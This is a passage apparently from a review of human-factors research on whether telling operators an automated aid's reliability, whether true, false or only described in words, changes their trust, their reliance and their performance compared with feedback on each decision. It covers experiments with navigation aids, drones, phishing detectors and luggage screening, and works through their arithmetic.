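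The stated reliability made no significant difference to the drivers' speed, time, distance or success. Trips took an average of 510 seconds when the stated figure was 75% and 483 seconds when it was 95%. The drivers did much better on their second run than on their first, whichever figure they heard before it. Average trip time fell from 551 to 442 seconds, and the number of drivers who ran out of time fell from 15 to 6. Kennedy and colleagues think that drivers learned during the first run to ignore the aid and follow the route they had studied, and did the same in the second run even if they had just heard that the aid was 95% reliable.

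The drivers had good reason to disregard the 95% figure. In each run, the aid's fourth instruction led them away from the route they had studied, which they would have recognised at once. A 95% reliable aid has only about a 19% chance of making an error in its first four instructions. It should make about one error over the route's 18 choice points, but Kennedy and colleagues describe the aid as only occasionally correct for the rest of the first run. After that run, drivers had strong evidence that the aid was not 95% reliable.

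This experiment could have missed a benefit of disclosure. Every driver heard a reliability figure, so there is no comparison with drivers who were told nothing. The aid sent drivers off the studied route in both runs, so a driver who trusted it more after hearing "95%" had no reason to drive better. The estimated effect on trip time is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from 61 seconds slower with the higher figure to 114 seconds faster. The researchers recorded how well people drove but not how often they followed the aid, so drivers may have used it differently without any effect on their times. The experiment does show that experience with an aid can easily outweigh a stated reliability figure.

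When the stated reliability is true, experience should lead operators in the same direction, so telling them may mainly save time. Schuler's *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (2024) compared people who knew how likely the aid's outputs were to be correct with people who had to find out from the outcome of each trial. The participants, 26 people in each group, used the aid to search drone images for threats while also doing a joystick task. Those with the information adjusted their behaviour slightly faster, which is consistent with the figure mainly saving time.

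### Knowing when to doubt the aid

An operator who is given a single reliability figure knows how often to expect errors but not where. Talone (2019), in *The Effect of Reliability Information and Risk on Appropriate Reliance*, tested the effect of fuller information in a virtual reality simulation. Participants watched the perimeter of an area while a robot searched the area for target objects. The robot was 90% reliable in some environments and only 10% reliable in others. Some participants received minimal information about its reliability, while others received complete information, including which factors influenced it.

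Participants with complete information used the robot more appropriately, relying on its decisions more when it was performing well and less when it was performing poorly. A single average would have been of little use to them. If the robot had spent equal time in both kinds of environment, its overall reliability would have been 50%, which doesn't match its reliability in either. That average would have given a person no basis for relying on the robot more in one environment than in the other, whereas knowing what made it fail would have.

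Talone's experiment is good evidence that this sort of information helps, but the complete information included both the robot's reliability and the reasons for it, so it is hard to tell how much the reliability figures contributed. Someone who knew only that the robot did badly in certain environments might have done just as well.

Talone also told some participants that the consequences would be serious if the robot missed a target, and others that the consequences would be minor. This had no effect on how appropriately people used the robot. An ideal operator would check more when misses are worse. Participants may have ignored the stakes, or they may have checked more in both kinds of environment, which would leave the difference between good and poor environments unchanged.

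Operators who supervise several aids face a similar problem, because they have to track each aid's reliability separately. In *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents*, Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016) had participants control four simulated drones, each with a system that classified targets as enemy or friendly. Participants could verify a classification by looking at the image. When one drone was inaccurate and participants had information about performance, they verified more classifications, spent longer doing so and made less accurate decisions. They also rated the other three drones as less trustworthy, although those three were always right.

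Operators who distrust the three perfect drones lose time checking their classifications, and overruling them can only add errors. A supervisor who warns operators about one poor aid therefore risks making them worse at using the good ones.

Du and colleagues nevertheless count this experiment among the successes of disclosure. They report that participants who knew the drones' overall rate of correct identifications chose a better strategy and performed better. The two accounts may involve different comparisons, since the information could have helped participants on average while one bad drone still damaged their trust in the rest. Walliser and colleagues cautiously conclude that systems with several agents need carefully designed cues and training to stop distrust from spreading. Their experiment does not straightforwardly support telling operators a reliability figure.

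### Why some experiments find no benefit

Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) did not find that disclosure helped. In a simulation, their participants tracked a target, managed fuel and monitored a system at the same time. Automation handled the monitoring by resetting gauges that showed abnormal values, but it sometimes failed and participants had to step in. The experimenters told them that the automation caught "slightly under 100%" or "slightly above 50%" of the abnormal values, depending on the conditions. Du and colleagues report that these participants seemed to trust the automation no more appropriately, and to do the tasks no better, than participants in an earlier study who had not been told this.

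Bagheri and Jamieson's comparison with an earlier study is weak evidence. The earlier participants may have differed in skill or motivation, and small changes in the instructions or equipment could have hidden a benefit of disclosure or created the appearance of one. Randomly assigning participants within a single experiment would have left such differences to chance, but Bagheri and Jamieson did not do this. Their result should count for little against an experiment like Wang's, even though Wang's was small.

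Fletcher, Bartlett, Cockshell and colleagues (2017) also found no benefit. Participants looked for targets in simulated sonar data, where rings on the display showed how likely each return was to be a target. The rings did not seem to improve their overall ability to tell targets from noise, though a reliability figure should hardly affect that ability. Knocton and colleagues also found that informed people were no better at telling mines from other objects.

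| Experiment | What the informed people knew | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Chance that "unknown" meant enemy | Untold group | More appropriate trust and use |
| Dzindolet and colleagues | Number of errors in 200 trials | Untold group | Higher ratings of the aid |
| Talone | Robot's reliability and its causes | Group with minimal information | More appropriate use |
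| Schuler | Chance that an output was correct | Untold group | Slightly faster adjustment |
| Walliser and colleagues | Drones' performance | Accounts differ | Mixed |
| Bagheri and Jamieson | Approximate hit rate | Earlier study | No clear benefit |
| Kennedy and colleagues | Stated reliability of 75% or 95% | The other figure | No difference in driving |

Sample size doesn't explain the pattern, since Wang and colleagues found a benefit with 24 people and Kennedy and colleagues found no effect with 41. But small samples make every row of the table less certain, and some of the disagreement is probably due to chance as a result.

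Whether a figure is true and whether it answers the operator's question probably matter more than how precise it is. Bagheri and Jamieson's wording was vague, but it clearly distinguished automation that caught nearly everything from automation that missed almost half, and a more exact number would hardly have changed what participants should do. Kennedy's figures were exact but did not match what drivers experienced. Wang's participants had to decide what to do about an "unknown" target, and the figure they received was the probability that such a target was an enemy. Bagheri and Jamieson's participants had to decide how often to look at the gauges. For that they needed to know how often a gauge would need their attention, which also depends on how common abnormal values are. Du and colleagues suspect that hit rates are less helpful for this reason, and separate experiments have compared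 the different kinds of figure.

Feedback better explains the size of the benefit. Telling people the aid's reliability should help most when they can't easily learn it from experience, as in Wang's experiment, and least when they see the outcome of every trial, as in Schuler's. Schuler also pooled earlier experiments and found that the more often an aid's alerts and silences were correct, the more often people followed them without checking. Operators do adapt to the aids they have, so a stated figure can only add to an adjustment they may already be making.

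A heavier task load could make it more or less useful to tell operators how reliable the aid is. An operator with three tasks has less attention to spare for tracking the aid's record, so being told its reliability should help her more. But she also has less time to act on that information. Knowing that the automation misses half of all faults is of little use if she can't check the gauges more often. The evidence is also mixed. Participants in Bagheri and Jamieson's experiment had three tasks and showed no clear benefit, but Talone's participants, who watched a perimeter while supervising a robot, did benefit.

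The results depend most on what was measured. The clearest benefits were in ratings of the aid, shifts of the response criterion and how closely people's use of the aid followed its reliability. Studies that measured driving times or the ability to tell targets from noise mostly found no benefit. This is partly to be expected from the arithmetic of the friend-or-foe task, where a large improvement in how people use an aid may raise their accuracy by only a point or two. An organisation that starts telling its operators how reliable their aids are should therefore not expect many fewer mistakes, unless the operators had been badly over-using or under-using those aids.

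## What does a stated figure add when operators also get feedback on every decision?

People seem to use a stated reliability figure differently from a record of outcomes, even though an operator who gets feedback after every decision can work out her aid's reliability herself and should soon have little need for the figure. The main evidence comes from experiments on phishing emails, which pose as trustworthy messages to obtain passwords or other sensitive information. In these experiments, a stated figure changed how people rated an aid, while feedback changed both their ratings and their use of it.

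### The gap in choices between gambles

Suppose someone can have £1 for certain or a ticket with a 5% chance of winning £20. Both are worth £1 on average. If she reads that the chance is 5%, she will tend to give the rare prize more weight than its probability warrants, which makes the ticket attractive. If she learns about the tickets by opening ten of them, she has a 60% chance of seeing no prize, in which case she will probably take the pound.

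People tend to give rare outcomes more weight when the odds are described to them than when they learn the odds from experience, a difference called the description–experience gap. Hertwig and colleagues reported it in 2004, and Wulff and colleagues covered the later research in a 2018 meta-analysis. In *The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust* (2016), Chen, Xiong and colleagues call the gap robust and ask whether it also applies to automated warnings.

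When an aid is right 95% of the time, the rare outcome is an error. If the description-experience gap applies, operators who read the figure will worry too much about errors and under-use the aid, while those who learn from experience will worry too little and over-use it. When an aid is right 5% of the time, the rare outcome is a success, so the prediction reverses. When an aid is right 60% of the time, neither outcome is rare, so the gap should be small.

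The prediction is less certain for aids than for lottery tickets, because experience doesn't always lead operators to neglect errors. In the ship classification experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues, people's estimates of an aid's reliability dropped sharply just after an error. An operator whose aid failed a minute ago may well trust it less than someone who has only read that it is right 95% of the time.

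### Why an aid is not a gamble

Unlike a gambler, who has only the odds to go on, someone using a phishing detector can also look at the email, which limits how much misjudging the odds can affect her decisions.

Suppose half of an operator's emails are phishing and she would classify 69% of them correctly on her own (a d′ of 1). The aid is right 90% of the time, whether it labels an email as phishing or legitimate, and her errors are independent of the aid's. If she combines her own judgment with the aid's in the best way, she will follow the aid on 99% of emails and be right about 90% of them. If the 10% chance of an error feels to her like 20%, she will follow the aid on about 95% of emails and be right about 89% of them. In a test with 20 emails, that difference is less than one email, so the gap could exist and still be very hard to see.

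Operators also learn more from feedback than a gambler does. A gambler who opens a ticket learns only about the tickets, but a user who learns that an email was phishing finds out whether she was right as well as whether the aid was. She may also get better at recognising phishing emails.

Research on gambles usually compares people who are told the odds with people who learn them from experience. An operator can have both a stated reliability figure and feedback, so experimenters can give people either, both or neither and test whether each has an effect.

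### The phishing experiments

*The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust* (Chen, Mishler and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments in which participants judged whether emails were phishing, with advice from an imperfect detection system. The researchers varied the system's reliability, whether participants read a description of that reliability, whether they got feedback, and whether the emails were easy or difficult to judge.

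*Human Trust in Automation in a Phishing Context* (Chen, Proctor and Li, 2016) sets out the project's measures. The subjective measure of trust was a rating of how trustworthy the warnings were. The objective measure was whether participants did what the system recommended, which earlier sections call use. Performance was the overall quality of participants' decisions.

Feedback made participants' ratings and their use of the system match its reliability more closely. The description affected only the ratings. A more reliable system improved performance substantially, though how much may have depended on how difficult the emails were.

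The user from the example above illustrates well-calibrated use of an aid. In the table, she either knows her aid's reliability or assumes that any aid is right 75% of the time. In both cases she combines its advice with her own evidence in the best way possible, given what she believes about its reliability.

| Her belief | Agreement with a 90% aid | Agreement with a 60% aid | Accuracy with a 90% aid | Accuracy with a 60% aid |
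|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true reliability | 99% | 68% | 90% | 71% |
| 75% for either aid | 92% | 86% | 88% | 68% |

As in the friend-or-foe task, knowing the aid's true reliability should change how much operators use it far more than how accurate they are. The description didn't help operators match their use more closely to the aid's reliability, which is stronger evidence that it added little than finding no effect on accuracy would be.

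The same arithmetic suggests why the difficulty of the emails could matter. Replacing a 60% aid with a 90% aid raises this user's accuracy by about 20 percentage points. If the emails were easy enough for her to get 93% right on her own, the same replacement would raise her accuracy by only about 3 points.

### Why feedback may have changed use when the figure did not

Someone who has read that a system is right 90% of the time can easily give it a high rating without changing her mind about any email. To act on the figure, she has to accept the system's answer when she disagrees with it. For that she needs to know how good her own judgement is, which she can't learn from the figure.

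Each time the user disagrees with the aid, feedback shows her which of them was right. The user who is right 69% of the time would privately disagree with a 90% reliable aid on roughly 7 of 20 emails, and the aid would be right on about five or six of those. She would disagree with a 60% reliable aid on roughly 9, and it would be right on only three or four. After 20 emails, she has seen that she does better to defer to the first aid when they disagree, but not to the second. Feedback's effect on people's self-confidence also helps explain why they under-use very reliable aids.

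However, some of the effect of feedback may be unrelated to trust. A user who ignored the aid completely would still agree with a 90% reliable aid on 65% of emails and with a 60% reliable one on 54%, because she and the better aid are both right more often. If feedback taught her to recognise phishing, so that she got 77% right on her own, she would agree with the two aids on 72% and 55% of emails. The gap would grow from 11 to 16 points, and her use would look better calibrated although she was still ignoring the aid.

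Experimenters could separate these two effects of feedback by recording each participant's answer before showing the aid's advice, as Holland and colleagues did with coloured squares. They could also tell participants only whether the aid was right on a separate set of emails, which would inform them about the aid without giving them practice at the task. For now, we can be more confident that feedback helped people use the system well than that it did so by teaching them how reliable the system was.

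The result also doesn't show that operators always ignore a figure when they act. Wang's friend-or-foe participants used their aid more appropriately when they had a figure, but that figure referred directly to the output they had to act on. A general reliability figure for a phishing detector covers both its warnings and its all-clears, which may not be equally trustworthy.

### False alarms, misses and the limits of a single percentage

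In *Automation Error Type and Methods of Communicating Automation Reliability Affect Trust*, Chen, Mishler and Hu (2021) went on to study the kind of error an aid makes together with ways of telling people about its reliability. In an experiment by the group on the same two factors, 510 people recruited online each classified 20 emails with a detection system that was right either 60% or 90% of the time. The system's errors were all false alarms for some participants and all misses for others. The researchers conveyed its reliability through an exact percentage or immediate feedback.

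Participants agreed less often with the system that gave false alarms than with the one that missed phishing emails. When the system was only 60% reliable, participants whose system missed phishing emails agreed with it too often, but feedback reduced this. Self-reported trust followed a similar pattern.

Suppose 10 of the 20 emails were phishing. A 60% reliable system that makes only misses would label 18 emails as legitimate, 8 of them wrongly, and correctly flag the other 2. A system that makes only false alarms would flag 18 emails, 8 of them wrongly, and correctly clear the other 2. The stated figure is 60% for both, but the first system's warnings are always right and its all-clears are right only 10 times out of 18, while the second system's all-clears are always right and its warnings are right only 10 times out of 18.

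Without feedback, a user can also notice false alarms more easily than misses. If the system flags an ordinary message, she may see nothing wrong with it and conclude that the system is mistaken. A successful phishing email looks ordinary too, so when the system clears it, she has no reason to object. She and the system then make the same error, and because they agree, she thinks both are right. From a figure of 60%, she can expect about eight wrong answers, but she can't tell that all eight will be among those that clear a message. With feedback, she learns this from the first few misses.

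Higher reliability and feedback both made participants more accurate, but the percentage alone did not. This is weak evidence that participants ignored the percentage, because even perfect use of it would have raised accuracy by only two or three points in the example above. The researchers still list a description among the things that improved performance, and they recommend showing users both the description and feedback when an aid is reliable. The percentage may therefore have helped in some combinations, though not by itself.

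They also suggest that if an unreliable system must make one kind of error, false alarms are preferable to misses. That fits the finding about misplaced agreement, but the right design for a detector also depends on how much harm a stolen password does compared with a legitimate email that nobody answers, and on how many false alarms people will tolerate before they stop reading warnings. A test with 20 emails is too short to measure that tolerance.

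### Feedback about the aid or about the operator

In the phishing experiments, people received feedback on their own performance and the system's together. Sarter and Lu (2019), in *Feedback on system or operator performance*, tried to separate the two. Two groups of ten people identified targets with the help of automation whose reliability changed. One group received feedback on the automation's performance and the other on their own. The four scenarios differed in the size and duration of the change in reliability.

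Participants who received feedback on the automation adjusted their estimates of its reliability sooner, particularly when the change in reliability was large and long-lasting. Their trust ratings and performance did not differ from the other group's. Sarter and Lu take this as a sign that trust and performance are closely linked, and that both matter more than perceived reliability in whether people rely on automation.

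The pattern is partly a matter of logic. When there are only two possible answers and feedback follows each decision, feedback on the operator's answer and feedback on the aid's answer contain the same information. If an operator learns that she was right and remembers that the aid disagreed with her, she can deduce that the aid was wrong. Few people will keep remembering the aid's answer and making this deduction after every decision in a demanding task, and feedback on the aid makes it unnecessary.

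The lack of an effect on trust and performance is much less certain. With only ten people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Every participant also got some kind of feedback, so the experiment can't show how either kind compares with none. It is a second case where better information about an aid changed people's beliefs without visibly changing what they did. In the phishing experiments that information was a stated figure, and here it was a form of feedback.

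### Do a figure and feedback add to each other?

For a perfectly rational operator, a stated figure and feedback on every decision would be close substitutes. Suppose the user in the example starts with a guess of 75% and gives it as much weight as five earlier cases. After 20 emails with feedback, she has seen 18 correct answers from an aid that is 90% reliable, and she estimates its reliability at 87%. If the aid is 60% reliable, she has seen 12 correct answers and estimates 63%. She would then agree with the 90% aid on 98% of emails and with the 60% aid on 71%, compared with 99% and 68% if she knew the exact figures. A stated figure would have helped her with the first few emails and made almost no difference by the twentieth. The drone experiment by Schuler fits this well, since figures only slightly sped up people's adjustment from feedback.

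In the phishing results, the figure alone improved people's ratings of the system but not their use of it. It should have improved both if it conveyed the same knowledge as feedback, so the results do not fit the idea that the two are simple substitutes. The most plausible reading is that they teach people some of the same beliefs about an aid, but feedback is mainly what changes behavior. Most of the evidence for this comes from one research group and one kind of task, so it would be unwise to estimate the size of either effect.

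These experiments also have not reproduced the gap found with gambles. Chen and colleagues describe their result as extending that gap from rare events to common ones, but the gap with gambles concerns how much weight people give to a rare outcome, while their result with phishing warnings concerns which measures of trust respond to a figure and which to feedback. To reproduce the original gap, researchers would have to show that when an aid seldom fails, people who have only read its reliability follow it less than people who have only experienced it.

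In everyday use, people often have neither a figure nor feedback. Chiantera, Arciulo and Di Nocera (2026), in *Cybersecurity Warnings as Safety-Relevant Learning Mechanisms*, reviewed 17 studies of how people respond to security warnings. None gave clear evidence that participants found out whether their responses were correct, and none tested whether safer behaviour lasted or carried over to new threats. Chiantera and colleagues distinguish closing a phishing email because of a warning from learning, which would let the user recognise a similar email later without a warning.

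An organisation can state a figure in one sentence, but it can give immediate feedback only on cases where it already knows the answer, such as test emails that it sends to its own staff. It will therefore be tempted to choose the figure. Comparing how often staff follow the detector's correct and incorrect advice on test emails would be a better check of whether the figure helped than asking them whether they trust the detector. In the phishing experiments, stating a figure improved ratings, so a survey could suggest that disclosure had worked even if staff were handling their email just as before.

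## What happens when the stated figure is wrong?

When a stated figure is true, an operator's experience will eventually agree with it, so it is hard to tell which of the two shaped her beliefs. A false figure lets researchers separate their effects. If an aid is right 75% of the time and she has heard 90%, her estimate after a day's work shows how far experience has replaced the figure. Kennedy's ambulance drivers heard a figure of 95% that didn't match what they saw. They seem to have disregarded it within one run, but their driving times are weak evidence of what they believed.

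### A 75% reliable aid introduced as better or worse

Barg-Walkow and Rogers, in *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*, had people do two tasks at once with an aid that was right 75% of the time. They told one group the aid was 90% reliable, another 75% and a third 60%. One experiment lasted two days and a second lasted four. In both, they measured what participants expected of the aid, how reliable they later judged it to be, how much they complied with it and relied on it, and how well they did the tasks.

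Before they used the aid, participants in each group expected it to be as reliable as they had been told. In both experiments, the estimates of those told it was 90% reliable no longer differed from its true reliability after the first day. Those told 60% underestimated its reliability throughout, even in the experiment that lasted four days. The groups differed little in how they used the aid, and their use generally stayed the same or increased with experience.

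### How fast should experience replace a false figure?

Like the pilot who gave the manufacturer's figure the weight of 50 cases, an operator can give a stated figure s the weight of w trials. If she then sees k correct outputs in n, her estimate is

(w × s + k) / (w + n)

Suppose operators give the stated figure as much weight as 20 trials of experience, and the aid is then right in 75 of 100 trials. An operator who was told 90% now estimates the aid's reliability at (18 + 75)/120, or 77.5%, and one who was told 60% estimates it at (12 + 75)/120, or 72.5%.

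| Outcomes seen, 75% of them correct | Estimate after hearing 90% | Estimate after hearing 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 60% |
| 20 | 82.5% | 67.5% |
| 100 | 77.5% | 72.5% |
| 400 | 75.7% | 74.3% |

The two errors are always the same size, because each is the original 15 points multiplied by w/(w + n), where w is the weight given to the stated figure, measured in trials, and n is the number of outcomes seen. A larger weight slows both groups' correction equally. If people who heard 60% were still 5 points too low after 300 outcomes, the figure would need a weight of 150 trials, but then people who heard 90% should still be 5 points too high.

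The delta rule, which fitted many people's estimates in the ship classification experiments, has the same symmetry, but the original error fades faster. With a learning rate of 0.1, less than 1% of that error remains after 50 outcomes. Neither model explains why the high figure lost its influence in a day while the low figure's influence lasted four days.

### Why did only the low figure last?

Part of the difference may come from the statistics. The experiment no longer detected a difference between the 90% group and the truth, but one could still have existed. If one group were 4 points too high and the other 6 points too low, only the second error might be statistically significant, even though the two are close in size. Comparing the sizes of the two errors directly would be a better test. But the pattern appeared in both experiments, so chance is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

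A general tendency to underestimate aids could also explain why people who heard 90% end up nearly accurate while those who heard 60% end up too low. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* notes that people often judge imperfect aids to be less reliable than they are, perhaps because they expect automation to be flawless. If this takes 3 points off everyone's estimate, the model gives 74.5% after 100 outcomes for people who heard 90%, and 69.5% for people who heard 60%. The high group looks accurate because the general underestimate offsets the remaining influence of the inflated figure. In the low group, both errors reduce the estimate. This account predicts that people who heard the true 75% would also end up a little low. It works only while the false figures keep some influence, after which all three groups should be equally low.

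The same record is also stronger evidence against a stated figure of 90% than against one of 60%. An aid that is right 90% of the time should make about 10 errors in 100 cases, so 25 errors is five standard deviations above the expected number. An aid that is right 60% of the time should make about 40, so 25 is only about three standard deviations below. Someone who abandons the stated figure once the odds favour the true figure of 75% by 20 to 1 would need about 32 outcomes to abandon 90% and about 60 to abandon 60%. This difference could explain why people told 60% are slower to correct their belief at first, but not why their belief is still too low on the fourth day.

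People may find a low figure more credible. A manufacturer has an obvious reason to exaggerate a product's reliability and hardly any reason to understate it, so a participant might give "60%" as much weight as several hundred trials and "90%" only as much as a few. Researchers could test this by attributing both figures to an independent laboratory, which should make the two errors more equal.

A low figure may also change what people notice. Madhavan, in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, suggests that people who expect little of a newly developed aid are more sensitive to its "easy" errors, such as missing a target they spotted themselves. If people who are told the aid is 60% reliable watch for errors and remember them better, their experience will seem to confirm the figure. Yang's picture-recognition experiment gave no sign that people overreact to failures, but nobody had led those participants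 to expect a poor aid.

Early information can have a lasting effect even when it comes from experience. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, an aid's initial reliability affected how much people trusted it, but their trust didn't follow later changes in reliability, even though they got immediate feedback on their performance. But this persistence should preserve a high figure as well as a low one, so it can't explain the difference. Greater credibility and closer attention to errors could keep beliefs low for days and seem the most promising explanations, but both are still guesses.

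### Why use changed so little

A false figure can change what an operator believes without giving her any reason to act differently. If she has only the aid's output to go on and both kinds of error are equally bad, her best choice is to follow every output, whether the stated figure is 60%, 75% or 90%.

If an operator can check the aid's output, a wrong figure matters only when it leads her to the wrong decision about checking. In the earlier example, an error lost 10 points and a check deducted 2, so checking was worthwhile when an output was less than 80% likely to be correct. An operator told that a 75% reliable aid was 90% reliable would wrongly skip the checks at first. If she gave the stated figure the weight of 20 trials, her estimate would fall to 80% after 40 outcomes, and she would then start checking. An operator told that the same aid was 60% reliable would rightly check from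 the start, so it would do no harm if she never corrected her belief.

The same low figure of 60% would be more harmful with a better aid. If the aid were right 85% of the time, an operator who had been told 60% would check its first 80 outputs, none of which would be worth checking. Barg-Walkow and Rogers conclude that false reliability statements do not appear to affect use. Their result is good evidence about the effect of moderate misstatements about a mediocre aid, but applying it to a very reliable aid that operators believe is poor would be risky.

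### Descriptions without a number

Many operators hear only a description from a manufacturer or a colleague, not a figure. Mayer and colleagues tested the effect of such descriptions in three studies. In the first, in which nobody used the warehouse system, the favourable description raised students' expectations by 5 points and the unfavourable one lowered them by almost 16. The descriptions differed in the company's history, its technology, how much the system had been tested and how well it should perform.

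The students' estimates varied much more for the unfavourable description, with a standard deviation of 20 points compared with 4 for the favourable one. An unproven system might be right 90% of the time or 50%, so readers given only a description have to guess. Giving them a number removes most of that disagreement, even if the number is wrong.

The second study measured how people used a simulated tractor's collision warning system, which was right 90% of the time. Students told it was a proven product expected it to detect 86% of obstacles, while those told it was a prototype expected 59%. Over the next half hour, they could check for obstacles by holding down a key, but they couldn't steer while holding it. The first group checked about twice on average and the second about 31 times, and the difference persisted as the system made a dozen errors.

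These averages come from only 13 people. Mayer and colleagues lost the data of seven other participants to a simulator fault and excluded two more for checking far more often than the rest. One of those two had heard the favourable description, and including that person would have raised the group's average considerably. The study is at most a reason to run a larger experiment.

An experiment with a similar design suggests that a description can also interfere with learning. Mayer, Fisk and colleagues (2006), in *Don't Let Me Down*, gave people high, low or neutral expectations of a collision avoidance system that made either only false alarms or only misses. Only people with neutral expectations began to adapt to the kind of error the system made.

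### A larger test with 120 people

Mayer and colleagues' third study included 60 students and 60 people with an average age of about 71. Participants matched bar codes on incoming packages while an aid told them when a truck was full and ready to leave. They could check the truck themselves, but then they couldn't see the packages. The aid was right 90% of the time for three blocks of 40 trucks. Its errors were all false alarms for half the participants and all misses for the other half.

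Mayer and colleagues told one group of students that the aid was a proven system that would make no errors, and another that it was an untested prototype. They told a comparison group that the aid was very reliable but could make errors, and explained what false alarms and misses were. In the first block, the "proven" group depended on 58% of the aid's outputs, the "prototype" group on 41% and the comparison group on 35%. The researchers found no significant effect of the descriptions after that block, and concluded that such effects last no more than 20 to 30 minutes.

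The table shows how often the students complied with alerts. The technical report's compliance averages for the first block conflict with its other results, so the table's figures for that block are calculated from the report's averages for dependence and reliance.

| Description of the aid | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proven, no errors | 70% | 62% | 58% |
| Untested prototype | 54% | 47% | 48% |
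| Very reliable, but can make errors | 49% | 55% | 54% |

The gap between the "proven" and "prototype" groups hardly shrank between the first two blocks and was still about 10 points in the third. The standard error of this gap is also about 10 points, because each group had 20 people and their results varied so much. The effect may have faded, but these data aren't enough to establish that it disappeared. By contrast, the gap between the "proven" group and the group with the general warning fell from 21 points to 4.

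Participants learned from experience which outputs to doubt. Between the first and third blocks, students whose aid gave false alarms reduced their compliance from 47% to 35%, while students whose aid erred only by missing full trucks increased theirs from 68% to 72%. Unlike *Don't Let Me Down*, this study found no sign that high or low expectations prevented this learning. In a fourth block, the aid's reliability dropped to 60% without warning. Compliance then differed greatly with the kind of error, but not significantly with the original description.

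The older participants depended on the aid more than the students did and responded differently to the descriptions. They complied with the "prototype" about as often as with the "proven" system. Those given the general warning complied 16 to 20 points less than the "proven" group in each of the three blocks. This difference wasn't statistically significant, but it hints that an accurate warning that an aid can err may affect people more than an exaggerated account of how new and untested it is.

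The pay-offs suggest that telling people about possible errors did not make them depend too little on the aid's alerts, at least with the aid that gave false alarms, though Mayer and colleagues worry that it has this effect. Sending off a truck after a false alert lost 200 points and gave up the 100 points for a full load, so if one alert in ten was false, following alerts without looking lost about 30 points per alert on average. Looking at the truck took time from a task that earned students 10 points per package, so it was worth doing unless it lost them three packages. People who checked less because they had heard that the system made no errors were probably relying on it too much.

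### "Expert" and "novice" aids

A single word can also set expectations. According to Mayer and colleagues, Madhavan and Wiegmann (2007) had people search X-ray images of luggage for weapons with the same aid, labelled either "expert" or "novice". When the aid was right 90% of the time, the label made no difference to compliance or reliance. When it was right 70% of the time, people at first followed the "expert" more than the "novice", then followed it less after seeing it make errors.

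The label therefore had a weaker effect than the warehouse descriptions, which changed how the students used an aid that was right 90% of the time. Mayer and colleagues think that screening was simple enough for people to notice how good the aid was, while the warehouse task kept them too busy to notice. This fits the model, in which someone who notices only one outcome in five takes five times as long to correct a false belief.

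Errors may damage an aid's reputation more when it has a flattering label. *Effects of Information Source, Pedigree and Reliability on Operators' Utilization* (Madhavan, 2005) compared automated and human advisers in a luggage-screening task. After errors, people's use of the "expert" automation dropped significantly relative to their use of the "expert" humans, although they still rated the automation as more trustworthy. Mayer and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wickens, Helleberg and Xu, in which pilots who knew their system was imperfect reduced their reliance on it less after its errors than pilots who didn't. High expectations can also make operators slower to discover an aid's first failures.

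What people are told about an aid matters more when they can't judge for themselves. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss had 41 students look for enemy targets in radar images that appeared for one second. They told some students that their aid was highly advanced and others that it was obsolete. The aid rated the chance of a target at 25%, 50% or 75%, and these ratings were accurate. The description had no significant effect when the images were clear. When the images were poor and the rating was 50%, students told that their aid was advanced reported a target on 66% of trials, compared with 53% for those told it was obsolete.

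Students with the "advanced" aid gave false alarms on 68% of images without a target, against 58% for the others. The label should not have mattered, because a rating of 50% gave no information about whether a target was present. The students got feedback after every decision, but feedback on each case doesn't guarantee that people will discard a misleading description within an hour.

Even a lukewarm description can make people trust an aid more than no description. Madhavan's *Is Ignorance Bliss?* reports a screening experiment with 40 students, whose aid was right on 70% of images in one half of the experiment and 90% in the other. Students who were told how the aid worked, and that it was new and unproven, rated their trust in it at 6.9 on average, compared with 5.6 for those told nothing. The informed students also relied more on its all-clears when it was 70% reliable (74% against 63%).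 The explanation of how it worked may have outweighed the admission that it was unproven, but the experiment varied both together, so their effects can't be separated.

Madhavan calls this more appropriate use. That is plausible for the all-clears but not for the alerts, which the informed students also tended to follow more. Only one bag in five held a knife, so if the 70% system detected 70% of the knives and cleared 70% of the harmless bags, about 90% of its all-clears were correct but only 37% of its alerts were.

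### Figures from tests that don't resemble the job

A stated figure can be wrong even if everyone is honest. A manufacturer might test a baggage detector on neatly packed bags and find that it is right 90% of the time, while at a busy airport it is right only 75% of the time. A guard who is told "90%" is then in the same position as the people in Barg-Walkow and Rogers's experiments who were told the aid was more reliable than it was.

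How much weight the figure should get depends less on the size of the test than on how closely the test resembles the job. If bags at the airport were just like those in the test, a result from 1,000 bags should count as 1,000 trials. But if detectors with a test score of 90% typically differ from that score by 6 or 7 points in the field, the figure should count as only about 20 trials, however many bags the manufacturer tested. A guard who mistakenly counted it as 1,000 would still put the detector's reliability at 89% after seeing it get 75 of 100 bags right.

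Experience can correct an inflated figure only if the operator finds out when the aid is wrong, and the guard seldom learns about missed weapons. If the detector does worse at the airport mainly because it misses more weapons, she may go on believing the 90% figure for years. The quick correction that Barg-Walkow and Rogers observed is therefore no reason to expect the same in jobs like hers.

Understating the figure as a precaution is also unsafe for a manufacturer. Operators might go on underestimating the aid for days, and if it is very reliable, they could waste time on needless checks. A supervisor would do better to explain what kind of cases the figure comes from and replace it with a local one as soon as possible. Opening a random sample of 100 bags would give the detector's reliability with a standard error of about 4 points, which is precise enough to tell 75% from 90%. If weapons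 are rare, the supervisor would have to plant some to learn how often the detector misses them.

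## Which reliability figure is most useful to an operator?

A supervisor who has measured a detector's performance on her own airport's bags can tell the guards how often the detector is right overall, how often its alerts are right, or what share of the weapons it catches. These figures can differ by more than 30 percentage points for the same detector, and guards may use it quite differently depending on which figure they hear.

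### Five figures from one table

Du and colleagues gave participants a simulated threat detector with the following record over 50 cases.

| | Threat present | No threat |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 13 hits | 11 false alarms |
| Silence | 2 misses | 24 correct rejections |

Five figures follow from these four counts.

| Figure | Meaning | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall reliability | Share of all outputs that are correct | (hits + correct rejections) / all cases | 37/50 = 74% |
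| Positive predictive value | Chance that an alert is correct | hits / (hits + false alarms) | 13/24 = 54% |
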